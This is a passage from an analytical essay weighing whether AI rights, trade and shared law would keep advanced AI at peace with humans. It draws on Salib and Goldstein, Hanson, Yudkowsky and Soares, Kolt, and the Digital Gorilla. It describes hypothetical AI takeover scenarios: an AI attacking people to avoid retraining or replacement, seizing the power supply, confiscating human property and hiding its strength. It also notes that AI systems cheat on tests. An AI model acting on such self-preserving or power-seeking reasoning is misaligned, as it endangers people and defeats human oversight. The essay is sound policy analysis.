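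A slower shift removes people's reason to attack. Suppose the AI's chance of winning rises by 5 percentage points a year, from 50 percent in the first year to 95 percent in the tenth. It could give people 76 units in the first year and 8 fewer each year after that, down to 4 in the tenth. At every point, people could expect at least as much from peace as from war, and the AI could expect more from peace. The AI ends up just as strong as it would after a faster shift, but people never face a sudden loss that it can't compensate them for in advance.

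An AI may also attack if it expects people to learn how to retrain it or a company to replace it with a newer model.

Salib and Goldstein recognise the problem but claim that trade avoids it because both sides gain. That claim is too strong, because in the example people still attack even though peace would save 200 units over the ten years.

Their limits on AI rights are a better answer. They would not let an AI improve its own abilities without human oversight, because people who expected it to become dramatically more powerful might break their promises to it first. They would deny it a right to copy itself, because its copies could soon outnumber people by orders of magnitude and act together. They would also deny it full privacy, which could hide its growing strength and make each side more likely to misjudge the other. But someone has to detect and punish violations, so people would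 have to enforce the limits while rough parity still held.

### How long an AI would need people

Trade restrains an AI only while people have something to sell. They could first sell resources such as computers, but once the AI had bought those, they would have only their work to offer.

Salib and Goldstein argue that human work could stay valuable even if AI were better at every task. They base this on *comparative advantage*, the ability to do a job while giving up less than someone else would. A lawyer who bills 1,000 dollars an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose 500 dollars in fees. She saves 200 dollars by paying an accountant 300 dollars to do it, even if the accountant is slower.

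An AI can copy itself to do more work, but it might run short of chips to run the copies on. Suppose that maintaining its servers would use computing time worth 100 to it, and a person would do the job for 20. The AI would save 80 by hiring the person. But the person needs electricity, land and food. If the AI could take these without a fight and put them to a use worth more than 80, it would do better to take them and maintain the servers itself. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve.

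Comparative advantage makes some trade worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee people a wage they can live on. American farmers kept about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still pull ploughs, but once farmers had tractors, most horses weren't worth the cost of their feed.

Salib and Goldstein admit that an AI would have no reason to trade with people if it could defeat them at almost no risk or loss and had no use for their work. If the first system considered for rights were that powerful, they write, "We are dead either way." They think an AI would have to be extraordinarily strong to reach this point, partly because people facing defeat could destroy the things it wanted.

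A moderate-power AI might use its rights to become stronger than people. Salib and Goldstein answer that without rights it would attack anyway, so at worst rights delay the conflict. But a delay could be disastrous if people had a fair chance of winning at the start and none later. Their answer also depends on conflict being nearly certain without rights. If people could have kept the AI under control without granting it rights, they would have given it wealth and influence for little in return.

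### A law that might leave people out

Unlike horses, people own property, and could live on rents and dividends if AIs respected their ownership. The economist Robin Hanson relied on this in *Prefer Law To Values*, a 2009 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He compared a future full of highly capable robots to a country where someone plans to retire. A retiree doesn't need the locals to share his values or want his skills, as long as they leave him and his savings alone. Hanson therefore thought that sharing an acceptable law with robots mattered more than sharing values with them. He argued that people could prosper for a long time if robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with people.

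This argument could hold even if human work lost its value, but only if AIs depended on a law that they couldn't easily rewrite to exclude people. If stronger AIs confiscated everything people owned, weaker AIs might fear being next.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, argue that AIs' need for the rule of law would not protect people. They make this case in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that there will be a society of AIs, because one AI might get far enough ahead to control everything, or several might build a joint successor that pursues all their goals. They say this is hard to predict, but they think people would be in danger even if many AIs did need property rules. The AIs could respect each other's property and take everyone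 else's without losing each other's trust, just as someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that he will steal from his neighbours.

AIs might also have ways to trust one another that people lack. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two AIs could inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be easier to check, or jointly supervise the building of a third AI that both trusted. People could not tell an honest proposal of this kind from a swindle. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a world where people legally own most things to a city that legally belongs to mice. Nobody could predict when the human residents would stop obeying the mice, but the arrangement would not last.

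History gives their argument some support. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the US Supreme Court refused to recognise land titles that private buyers had obtained directly from Native Americans. For generations, American courts protected settlers' property against other settlers while settlers and the government took Native land. The settlers whose property was protected did not generally conclude that it would be taken next. Hanson's retirees are also safer than people would be among AIs, because younger citizens have parents and expect to grow old, while no AI expects to become human.

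But excluding people might be harder if AIs and people owned shares in the same companies and owed money to the same banks. The idea that AIs could verify each other's motives is also a conjecture. If they couldn't, they might need courts and precedents as much as people do, and a precedent for confiscation would worry them more.

### Who would write and enforce the law

Hanson's retirees also need a law they can understand and use. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to sign contracts and bring lawsuits, and eventually to write, interpret and enforce the law themselves. A Brazilian city already used AI to draft legislation in 2023. An AI with influence over its own rules could make them more lenient. Kolt mentions that Anthropic credits several Claude models as co-authors of the constitution that guides Claude's behaviour, though people invited them to help.

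People might keep their legal rights but be unable to use them. Kolt warns that AIs could change rules faster than people could learn them, justify rulings with reasoning people couldn't follow, or demand precautions that only an AI could take. A few models would probably do much of this legal work, so the system that drafted a law and the one that judged cases under it might make the same mistakes.

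Kolt also doubts that sanctions would control such agents. Companies may not want to build AIs that can be punished by losing profitable business. People may be unable to disable an AI that is more capable than they are, and an AI's motives may be too unlike a person's for threats to work. He sees more promise in what Hart called the *internal point of view*, in which people treat a rule as a standard for judging their own conduct. But Kolt says it is an open question whether researchers can build an AI that has it, and AI systems often cheat on the tests people use to assess them.

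Another approach is to stop any single party from becoming too strong. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses, because of what the systems do. It doesn't claim that the systems are persons. It traces five kinds of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) and proposes dividing power among institutions that check each other, as a federal constitution does.

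This suits a period when AI systems are strong in some ways and dependent in others. An AI that influences what millions of people believe may still need a company's computers and a government's permission. But each check works only if somebody can punish the AI or refuse it something it needs. If governments, companies and voters all get their information from the same few models, they could lose that ability at the same time. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also assume a liberal democracy with a market economy, where power is already somewhat divided.

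### Where the disagreement lies

| Premise | Salib and Goldstein | Hanson | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| War would cost the AI a lot | Yes, unless it is extremely powerful | Helpful, but the shared law matters more | No, people could not put up much of a fight |
| Human work stays valuable | Possibly for a very long time | Not necessary | No, people would have too little to offer |
| AIs need people inside their legal order | Not necessary while trade pays | Yes, or at least can't easily exclude them | No |

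The two sides disagree partly because they have different AIs in mind. Salib and Goldstein concede that rights can't restrain a high-power system, which is the kind that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. They still disagree about how powerful an AI would have to be before trade stopped restraining it, and how long people would have before one became that powerful. If this took decades, people could adjust the terms of peace as the balance of power changed, but if it took months, they might face the sudden shift that leads to war in the ten-year example.

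The first two premises could also fail together. An AI now needs people to build chips, repair power lines and run factories, so a war with them would damage its own supplies. If robots could do all this work, people would be less useful to the AI and a war would do it less harm. A shared law could still protect people then, but only if it were harder for AIs to exclude people from it than it was for American settlers to exclude the Native Americans whose land they took.
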